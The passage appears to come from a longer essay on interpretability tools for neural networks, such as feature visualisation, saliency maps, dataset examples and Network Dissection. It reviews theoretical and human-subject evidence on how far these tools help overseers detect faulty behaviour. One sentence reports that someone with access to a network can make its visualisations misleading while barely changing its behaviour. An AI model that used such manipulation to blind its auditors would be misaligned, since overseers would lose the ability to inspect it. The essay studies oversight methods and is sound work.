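Olah and colleagues suspect that the structure of the networks also contributes to the noise. Some layers skip positions, or keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations. When a program calculates the gradient backwards through these layers, some pixels receive a larger gradient than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. They say they do not fully understand the noise, but it seems closely related to the slight alterations that make image networks give wrong answers.

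Researchers have spent much of the method's history looking for a better R. Some penalised differences between neighbouring dots or blurred the picture after every step. This removes noise but also discourages real edges. Others shifted, rotated or resized the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes could keep growing. A third group searched only among pictures that another trained network could generate. Those pictures look the most realistic, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

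The method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017 combines random transformations with a different way of describing the picture. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands to very fine stripes, and in ordinary photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The method adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of individual pixels, and scales them so that the fine stripes grow less easily. The program takes 2,560 steps, and before each one it shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again.

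With this recipe they made a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image network from Google. According to Google Research's post of the same title (2017), the pictures show the network detecting edges first and then building up textures, patterns and parts of objects. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the recipe to picture directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts such as "boat", and adds that without the transformations the results often contain fine-grained artefacts. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes a similar recipe with 2,048 steps and rotations of up to 15 degrees.

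A single picture can mislead even when it is clean. Olah and colleagues describe a channel whose picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then generated several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they shared a furry texture. Real photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. But the added term can introduce irrelevant details, because the pictures have to differ somehow. For another channel, the same method produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars, which raises the question of whether a single neuron is the right thing to picture.

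### Pictures for larger networks

The 2017 recipe often fails on newer, larger networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) compared the pictures it generated for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with real photographs. The generated pictures contained far too much fine detail, and adding more transformations did not help.

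Their own method, MACO, separates each wave in an image into its magnitude (its strength) and its phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and lets gradient ascent change only the phases. The picture therefore always has the mix of broad and fine detail found in an average photograph, and λ is no longer needed. MACO also records which areas received the largest gradients during the search and makes the rest transparent, so that viewers don't try to interpret leftover noise.

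Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that MACO still tended to repeat the same pattern all over a picture. They stopped maximising the activation. For a neuron inside the network, VITAL first collects the real image patches that activate it most. It records how strongly these patches activate each channel in several earlier layers, then adjusts an artificial picture until the picture produces a similar spread of activations. This discourages repetition because a picture covered with eyes, for example, would produce too many high activations in any channel that responds to eyes.

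Grass often appears behind birds, so a neuron that responds to beaks may have many reference patches with grass in them. To keep the grass out of the picture, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen neuron. The quality of the picture depends partly on that estimate and on which real images were available as references.

In 2026 Zhou, Luo and colleagues, in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed replacing the single peak with a varied set of pictures. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the activation it produces. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images with probability proportional to

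p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

where β sets how strongly activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one differs least from natural images by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the only possible inputs to the two-input neuron were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all equally common, then with β = 1 the method would draw them about 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. An overseer would mostly see the peak, but would also see some of the weaker inputs that the single picture leaves out.

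Zhou and colleagues draw such images with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Their method, EnergyDPS, also nudges the image towards a higher activation at every step. It is slower than earlier methods and needs more memory. The researchers acknowledge that it may also favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to how the network works, which is an old concern about generators.

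In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) make pictures without running a new search for each one. They train a small network to compress images into short codes, arranged so that images that produce high activation gather around one point and images that produce low activation gather around another. To make a picture, they take a real photograph, move its code towards the high-activation point, and use a diffusion model to turn the new code into an image. They applied this method to both artificial neurons and regions of the human brain.

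### Showing real inputs instead

A simpler method is to run a large collection of images through the network and display those that activate the neuron most. These dataset examples need no R, since every picture is real. For a channel, the program can also show where in each image the activation was highest, or mask everything else, as in *NeuronEye* (2026).

Erhan and colleagues identified the main difficulties in 2009. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of each image causes the activation. In the wolf classifier, the top training photographs for a neuron that responds to white ground would all contain wolves, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a wolf detector. An artificial picture might reveal the mistake, because gradient ascent should not produce a wolf if only the white ground raises the activation.

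Images that activate a feature only weakly also help explain it. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they help, using features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the activations of image networks. The researchers gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, an explanation of a feature and asked it to pick which of two new images activated the feature more, so guessing would score 50%. On photographs of birds, with features from the DINOv3 network, the model was right 66.3% of the time when the explanation consisted of the images that activated the feature most. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0%.

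Gu and colleagues also tried a new kind of picture, made by changing how active a feature is as the network processes an image. A decoder, trained to rebuild images from the network's activations, then turns the changed activations into a picture. If z is the feature's activation and w the direction it represents, the program adds (γ − 1)zw to the activations, so γ = 0 removes the feature and γ = 2 doubles it. By comparing the results, a viewer can see whether the feature has more to do with, say, the presence of a pattern or its density. Adding these pictures to the high and low examples raised accuracy on birds from 73.0% to 74.8%, but lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. The pictures seem most useful where the top images differ only in fine details.

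The choice of images also affects what people see. Zhou and colleagues show that in a random selection of all images above an activation threshold, many will be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace much of the selection. Displaying only the images with the highest activation avoids this, but shows the viewer just a few extreme cases. A more informative page would include examples from several levels of activation.

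### Matching neurons with named concepts

Studying a page of pictures for each of a network's thousands of neurons would be tedious. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the work by comparing each channel with a list of visual concepts. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) reports that their collection has 63,305 images, with labels marking the regions that belong to objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours.

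The program runs every image through the network and marks the regions where a channel is exceptionally active. In a later version that Feucht and Bau describe, these are the regions where the channel's activation is in its top 1%, and a separate network labels the images. The program then scores each concept by dividing the area where the marked regions and the concept's regions overlap by the total area they cover together. If a channel is highly active over 200 dots, snow covers 300, and 150 dots belong to both, the score is 150/350, or about 0.43. The concept with the highest score becomes the channel's label if that score is high enough.

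An overseer can then search the labels to see whether any channel in the wolf classifier matches snow. But the program can only choose labels from its list of concepts. If the list includes snow but not pale ground, a channel that responds to pale ground may get the label "snow". The method also ignores everything the channel does below the threshold and, like any picture of a single neuron, does not show whether the network's answer depends on that channel.

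### Marking the parts of one input that matter

Like LIME, saliency maps explain a single output, but most use the network's gradients instead of testing many altered copies of the image.

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the plain-gradient version for deep image networks in the same 2013 paper. The program calculates how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, which takes a single backward pass. It ignores whether the change would be up or down, takes the largest value among a pixel's three colours, and displays the results as a map. Although their network was trained on photographs without marked object locations, they could use the maps to locate objects in new ones. In a 2013 public contest, their method had an error rate of 46.4%, while the winner, which was trained with marked locations, had 29.9%.

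A gradient shows sensitivity, which is easy to confuse with contribution. For the two-input neuron at (1, 0), the gradient is (3, 4), so the map would mark x₂ more strongly than x₁, correctly showing that a small increase in x₂ would have more effect than the same increase in x₁. But x₂ is zero there and adds nothing to the activation, so a viewer who used the map to find out what produced the activation would get the wrong answer.

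Covering parts of the input gives a different result. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) hid one part of a picture at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. At (1, 0), replacing x₁ with zero switches the neuron off, and replacing x₂ with zero changes nothing, so x₁ gets all the credit. Covering can also miss parts of the input that matter. If a photograph contains two patches of snow and either is enough for the answer "wolf", covering one at a time may have no effect, and the snow will then look irrelevant on the map.

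Plain-gradient maps are often speckled, and Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, gives smoother ones. It works with the channels of a late layer, where each position covers a large part of the image:

1. The program calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. It averages these gradients over all positions in a channel, which gives one weight per channel.
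3. At each position, it multiplies every channel's activation by that channel's weight and adds up the results.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a channel that responds to snow has a weight of 2 for the answer "wolf", and one that responds to husky markings has a weight of −1. At the bottom of a picture their activations are 3 and 1, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. On the animal they are 0 and 4, which gives −4, which the program replaces with 0. The map is therefore bright at the bottom and dark on the dog. An overseer could see from this that there is a problem, but not whether the network responded to snow, to brightness or to a lack of grass. The grid is also coarse, often only 7 or 14 positions across. Fel and colleagues point out more generally that attribution shows where the important parts are, but not what the network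 found there.

### Maps of many activations, and pages of text

Pictures of single neurons do not show how neurons work together. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that the team's earlier pictures did not explain how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. In 2019 researchers at Google and OpenAI published activation atlases, which show combinations of activations from a whole layer.

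To make an atlas, a program runs about a million images through the network and picks one random position in each. It records the activations of all the layer's channels at that position as a list of numbers. An algorithm then places these lists on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be close together. The program divides the map into squares, averages the lists in each square, and uses activation maximisation to draw a picture of each average. The result looks like a map of the things the layer distinguishes, with animals in one area and buildings in another.

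Such a map could help an overseer notice a region she had not thought to look for. But squeezing hundreds of dimensions into two distorts distances, and averaging hides unusual cases. If one in a thousand of the lists in a square comes from a dangerous kind of input, it will barely affect the picture.

Language models need a different approach because gradient ascent changes the input gradually, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter, and words can't be adjusted in small steps. Researchers have found ways round this, but they usually show real text instead. A program runs a large collection of documents through the model and records a neuron's activation at every token, meaning each word or piece of a word. It then displays the passages with the highest activations and shades each token by its activation. A textbook chapter, also called *Feature Visualization*, mentions neurons found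 this way that fire at the end of a line or in web addresses.

These pages are easy to read, but they share the weaknesses of other dataset examples. Feucht and Bau discuss the possibility that a small model has one neuron for all text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in computer code and people shouting online. If the strongest examples for the small model's neuron were all acronyms, a reader would give it too narrow a label. Many pages now include passages that activate the neuron less strongly, which makes this mistake less likely.

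The table sets out what an overseer gets from each method and what she would have to find out in some other way.

| Method | What is shown | What is not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | An artificial input near the peak of a neuron's response | The range of other inputs that activate it |
| VITAL and EnergyDPS | More natural-looking pictures, in EnergyDPS a varied set | Which details come from the reference images or the generator |
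| Dataset examples | Real inputs with the highest activations | Which of their shared properties causes the activation |
| Changing a feature and decoding the result | How the picture changes as the feature gets stronger or weaker | Changes that the decoder cannot draw |
| Network Dissection | The listed concept that best matches a channel's most active regions | Concepts missing from the list, and weaker activations |
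| Plain-gradient saliency map | Pixels where a small change would most affect the output | How much each pixel contributes to the present output |
| Covering parts of the image | Parts whose removal changes the output | Parts that can stand in for one another |
| Grad-CAM | Rough areas that count in favour of a class | Which property of the area matters |
| Activation atlas | An overview of common combinations of activations in a layer | Rare combinations, and true distances between them |
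| Top-activating text | Passages where a neuron is most active | Weaker responses, and the neuron's effect on the model's output |

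## Does a picture show what the network does on ordinary inputs?

Activation maximisation produces an input that the network will probably never receive in use. An overseer can learn from it how a neuron responds to the photographs people actually send only if the neuron behaves much the same on other inputs as it does at its peak.

### Two neurons with the same peak

Suppose two neurons respond only to x, the share of a photograph that is white. Suppose also that x never exceeds 0.9 in ordinary photographs, because an animal always takes up some of the picture. One neuron has the activation f(x) = x. The other has g(x) = 0.5(1 − x) for x up to 0.9, and g(x) = x above that.

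Neurons f and g both reach their highest activation, 1, at x = 1, so the picture for each is the same blank white square. On ordinary photographs, as the white share grows from 0.2 to 0.8, f rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while g falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If an overseer labelled both neurons "snow", the label would be right for f but wrong for g on every photograph she cares about. She might notice the problem if she ran the search several times from different starting points, because gradient ascent on g from anywhere below x = 0.9 moves to x = 0 and stops there, at an activation of 0.5.

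Some assumptions about the network would exclude g, but a few of them still allow a similar function. For example, a network that only adds, multiplies and replaces negative numbers with zero computes a continuous function, so it cannot compute g, which jumps from 0.05 to about 0.9 at x = 0.9. But a small network can exactly compute a version of g in which a straight line joins the two parts between x = 0.9 and x = 0.91, and this version still decreases across all ordinary photographs.

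Knowing that the activation never changes direction as x grows would help more. A peak at x = 1 would then mean that more white never lowers the activation, which excludes both versions of g but leaves open how fast the activation rises. A limit on steepness can also help. If the activation can change by at most L times the change in x, then with L = 1, a peak of 1 at x = 1 guarantees an activation of at least 0.9 at x = 0.9. The continuous version of g has a slope of 86 in its steep part, and with L = 86 the guaranteed minimum falls to 0 when x is only about 0.012 below the peak. Changes too slight for a person to notice can alter an image network's answer, so a low limit probably doesn't hold for most image networks.

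### What the extremes can guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this point in *Don't trust your eyes*. They assume that the viewer knows the exact inputs that produce the highest and lowest activations, and the values of both activations, which is more than a picture usually provides. She must predict the activation for any other input. If she always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest values, her error is never more than half the range. Their theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error.

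The proof uses pairs of neurons for which all this information is the same. Suppose the lowest activation is 0, at x = 0, and the highest is 1, at x = 1. One neuron might stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb steadily to 1. Another might climb to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. At x = 0.5 their activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer can't tell whether the activation there is nearer its highest or its lowest value. Assuming that the activation never changes direction excluded g, but it does not allow accurate predictions here, because neither of these activations changes direction.

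Geirhos and colleagues considered several other assumptions. Knowing that the network was trained to minimise its average error does not help. If the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points, the guaranteed error might shrink from half the range to a quarter. The extremes are enough if the neuron has one input and its graph is a straight line. With two inputs, they can be insufficient even for a linear function. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach 1 at the point (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

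These are worst cases, and the theorem does not show that trained networks contain many neurons like g. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does. They also tested one of the theory's predictions, that simpler neurons should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of an image network, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during the search for a picture, and compared this with how well people had interpreted the same units in an earlier experiment. Units whose search began in a straighter line were easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). How far the whole search strayed from a straight line showed no such relation. They call the evidence preliminary.

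### Comparing pictures with photographs, layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, the same network that Olah and colleagues had visualised. They studied its output units because each stands for a known class, such as an airplane. They chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each with the 2017 method, and fed the pictures back into the network. If a picture made for "cat" shows what makes the network answer "cat" for real cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

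For each layer, they ranked the activations that each image produced and calculated the correlation between the rankings for two images. They then scaled the results so that a score of 1 means that artificial pictures and photographs of a class are as similar as two photographs of that class, and 0 means that they are only as similar as photographs of different classes. For example, if the correlation in some layer is 0.5 between two photographs of cats, 0.3 between photographs of a cat and an airplane, and 0.35 between a photograph of a cat and an artificial picture of one, the score is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

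The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as different from those for the picture of a cat as from those for a flower or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The network therefore reaches the same answer for the picture and the photographs largely through different processing. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, which the early layers respond to. They see the low scores in the middle layers as a problem, because Olah and colleagues had described neurons for parts of objects there.

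To check whether any unusual image would take an unusual route through the network, Geirhos and colleagues used two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the original photographs, but standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. Within either collection, photographs of the same kind of thing still activated the network much more similarly to each other than artificial pictures did to photographs, except in the last few layers. So either unusualness is not the cause, or the artificial pictures are far more unusual than photographs of things the network was never trained to recognise.

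The experiment covers ten classes, one old network and one way of making pictures. It also tests pictures of output units, whereas people mostly want pictures of hidden neurons whose role they don't know. The scores in some layers may rest on small differences, because the researchers left out a layer only if the two reference correlations were within 0.01 of each other. Newer methods may do better. VITAL, from Görgün and colleagues, would probably score higher, partly because it matches the activations of real image patches, which is close to what the test measures.

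A high score would not prove that a picture shows what a neuron detects, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the neuron detects cows.

Some recent results are more favourable to the pictures. *Probing the Probes* made pictures for six concepts, including "boat", "cat" and "pool table", and found by eye that they were consistent with the patterns in real images that strongly match those concepts. This does not conflict with the layer-by-layer result, since a picture can look like a boat to a person while the network still reaches the answer "boat" by an unusual route. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* is more cautious, noting that a modelled face area's strong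 response to the image optimised for it does not mean that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

All this concerns networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its pictures misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. They therefore think outside auditors should not rely on such pictures.

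### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

A saliency map is meant to explain the network's answer for a real photograph, so it avoids the problem of extreme inputs, but it may not depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made new maps of the same photograph at each stage. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so if its map looks the same as before, the map cannot have explained what the trained network was doing.

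When the researchers randomised layers of the network, the plain-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as the program calculates the gradient backwards, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. So did maps that combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Many people had liked these maps because they were sharp and followed the outlines of objects.

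For other methods, the result depended on how one examined the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the photograph, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. In its maps of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost completely. The bird stayed visible because a black background is no different from a black reference image, so the map is blank there whatever the weights are, and the object stands out.

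Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, an image-processing program that uses no trained network, produced maps that closely resembled some of those under test. If a map traced the outline of a husky, an overseer of the snow classifier could easily conclude that the classifier was relying on the animal, even though the same outline would have appeared for a network with random weights.

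Later work has qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to the loss of the weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. It used composite images in which only one of the objects determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did, and the maps marked the object that mattered. I don't think this fully vindicates these maps, because the experimenters knew which object mattered, which an overseer usually doesn't know.

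Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image network, found little similarity between the maps before and after the network's weights were randomised, and concluded that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support so strong a conclusion, because a program that scattered dots over the photograph according to the last digits of the weights would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed, even though its dots would explain nothing about the network.

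### When credit does not predict change

Even if a map depends on the weights, an overseer may still want to know what would happen if part of the input were different, for example whether the answer would still be "wolf" with less snow. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when attributions can answer such questions. Its theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP credits each feature by comparing the model's output with and without it, across many combinations of the other features. Both methods are complete, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some reference inputs. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature receives the credit that its own function would receive alone.

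The two neurons from earlier show the difficulty. For a photograph with a white share of 1/3, f and the continuous version of g both have an activation of 1/3. For an all-white reference picture, both have an activation of 1. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its credit to be 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 for both neurons. Yet a little more white in the photograph would raise f and lower g. The credit correctly accounts for the difference from the reference, but it does not answer the overseer's question.

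Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any two ways a model might behave near an input, provided that networks of that kind can compute simple piecewise linear functions. Someone who relies only on the credits can't guarantee that she will detect a behaviour more often than she raises a false alarm, so in that sense she does no better than guessing. However, all the usual methods give the right answer for a linear model, and the plain gradient also does for a small enough change.

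These are again worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether changing it would affect the output much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as credit applications, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image result may be less damaging because each question concerned a single pixel, whereas an overseer would ask about a patch of snow. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that crediting features one at a time fails even for some very simple functions of correlated features, but that crediting groups of features can succeed.

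Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model many times on altered inputs. They consider a model whose output can change no faster than its inputs, and ask whether a 5% change in some features can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs are enough to detect this with over 90% reliability for one feature, but ten features together take roughly 20,000, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. For questions about inputs close to a known one, this kind of testing from outside can be more dependable than a map, but it does not help with situations the overseer has not thought of.

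### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Dataset examples avoid some of these problems. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such examples would pass the layer-by-layer test automatically, since they are natural inputs. But their theorem also applies to dataset examples, because two neurons can share their top five or ten examples and respond differently to all other inputs. How a person interprets the examples also depends on the dataset they come from.

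In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Each set suggested a different clear meaning for the neuron.

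Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Two people agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random ones. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. The researchers also collected the sentences that most activated random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer, and both people found patterns in 82% of those sets. This suggests that a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

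Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the most extreme sentences in any collection tend to come from the same cluster and share a subject. The four collections also produce such different activations that a simple classifier can tell them apart, so changing the collection changes which cluster is at the top. The researchers checked how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% in both. If the patterns in the two collections were unrelated, we would expect 6.1%.

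They advise using several collections. The white-ground neuron looked like a wolf detector on the training photographs, but among photographs of kitchens, the ones that activate it most might show refrigerators. Either set alone would mislead, but together they suggest the right answer. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by using many kinds of text and studying only neurons that predict a particular next word, which may respond more consistently. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active in just one kind of text.

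### Pictures as hypotheses

One reply to these results is that people should use a picture to get an idea about the network and then test that idea in some other way. Geirhos and colleagues agree. They recommend the pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise people to combine them with dataset examples and other methods.

A white picture suggests that the snow classifier responds to snow, and an engineer can test this by checking how the classifier labels photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. If the picture was misleading, she has lost only an afternoon. A saliency map or a page of top examples would be useful in the same way, as long as somebody runs the test.

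The reply is less reassuring when the pictures suggest nothing. Suppose the overseer looks through a thousand of them for signs of a dangerous tendency and finds none. If some neurons are like g, their pictures show only what they do on inputs that never occur, so she has no hypothesis to test about what those neurons do on ordinary inputs.

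## What do people learn from the pictures when they are tested?

A picture gives an overseer a useful hypothesis only if she reads it correctly. Several research groups have tested whether people do, using tasks with right and wrong answers. Some experiments test whether people who have seen the pictures can predict how a neuron will respond to a new photograph. Others test whether the pictures help people notice that a network is faulty, which is closer to an overseer's job.

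Test results mean little without a comparison group. If people who have seen artificial pictures answer 80% of the questions correctly, the pictures may have taught them a lot, or the questions may have been easy. To tell which, researchers need a second group that saw no pictures, or saw something easier to produce, such as real photographs.

### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test for neurons in the middle of a network. They used GoogLeNet and the 2017 visualisation method of Olah and colleagues, and measured the average activation of a whole channel. In each trial, participants saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly,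 and had to say which was which. Guessing would score 50%. Reference images on the same screen showed what strong and weak activation looked like for that channel. Participants also rated their confidence and then learned the right answer.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. With artificial pictures as references, they chose correctly in 82% of trials (±4 points). Borowski and colleagues had included real photographs as a simple baseline, and were surprised when people did better with them, at 92% (±2 points). With photographs, participants were also more often very confident, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance.

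People clearly learned something from the artificial pictures, but they learned more from photographs sorted by activation. Anyone with a collection of photographs can sort it this way, without gradient ascent or a carefully chosen penalty.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references. With only one strongly activating reference, participants scored 65% if it was artificial and 73% if it was a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, they scored 72% with artificial images and 91% with photographs. The extra references helped most when they were photographs, and some participants said the weakly activating ones were important to their decisions. Publications often print a single artificial picture for each neuron, which was the least helpful of these displays. The scores are not very precise, since participants who saw eighteen artificial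 references scored 82% in the first experiment and only 72% in the second.

Borowski and colleagues also tested the common suspicions that only specialists can read such pictures and that researchers publish pictures of unusually clear neurons. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than others. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a modest effect in either case.

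Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural inputs. That seems right for an overseer whose system will receive ordinary photographs. She might still want artificial pictures to investigate inputs that nobody has collected, a use this experiment did not test.

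Participants' opinions of the artificial pictures varied widely. Some found them intuitive and others found them exhausting, with a neutral average rating. Channels that responded to clear shapes or parts of objects were easier. On the difficult channels, Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how participants had done it.

### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

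Someone can match similar photographs without knowing which part of them raises the neuron's activation. In the wolf classifier, a person who mistook the white-ground neuron for a wolf detector would still do well on photographs of wolves in snow. Artificial pictures are supposed to help people identify what the neuron responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering part of the image. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. A person who understood the white-ground neuron would choose the copy with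 the wolf covered and the snow visible, while someone who thought it detected wolves would choose the other.

The researchers recruited 323 online workers and collected data from 50 in each of five conditions. The researchers also took the test themselves to see how well people who certainly understood the task could do.

| Reference images | Online workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
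| None | 60% | 62% |
| Artificial pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for the online workers with artificial pictures. Among the online workers, only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

People without references scored above 50% because the photographs contain hints. For example, covering the main object often lowers the activation more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible scored 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer patch, though neither rule uses any information about the neuron. People shown the artificial pictures scored about four percentage points higher than these rules.

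This result seems more damaging to artificial pictures than the first one, because they should have been better than photographs for this task. But the test was limited because the square was always the same size, so it could cover only part of what mattered, or include something irrelevant. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

The averages hide large differences between neurons. People did well on a channel that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but on most channels they did little better than guessing. An overseer would therefore need to know which neurons she can read, and nobody has found an easy way to tell. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later tested whether people found a neuron easier to read when its activation was concentrated in one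 part of the image, or when few images activated it. They found no meaningful relation in either case.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

That later experiment mainly tested whether progress in image recognition had made networks easier to read. There was reason to hope it had, since networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on similar features. Larger networks also have more neurons, so each one might have to serve fewer purposes.

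Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers were asked about 767 randomly chosen neurons, using questions like those of Borowski and colleagues. They gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

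With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, with little variation between networks. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then, and the most recent designs appeared slightly harder. Artificial pictures helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers left vision transformers out of this part because there was no accepted way to make artificial pictures for them. One network trained to resist slight alterations produced more helpful artificial pictures than the ordinary version of the same network, but photographs were still much better.

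The 80% score came from questions that again used the most extreme photographs in the collection. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same references but repeated the test with photographs that activated the neuron less extremely, starting at the 99th percentile of its activations. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were artificial pictures.

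This change was smaller than it may sound, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do. In a collection of 1.2 million, about 12,000 would activate it even more. People who had studied the top nine thus had trouble recognising others that activated the neuron strongly. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem allows for neurons whose extremes reveal little about the rest of their behaviour, and this experiment suggests that people also struggle to infer the rest from the extremes in real networks.

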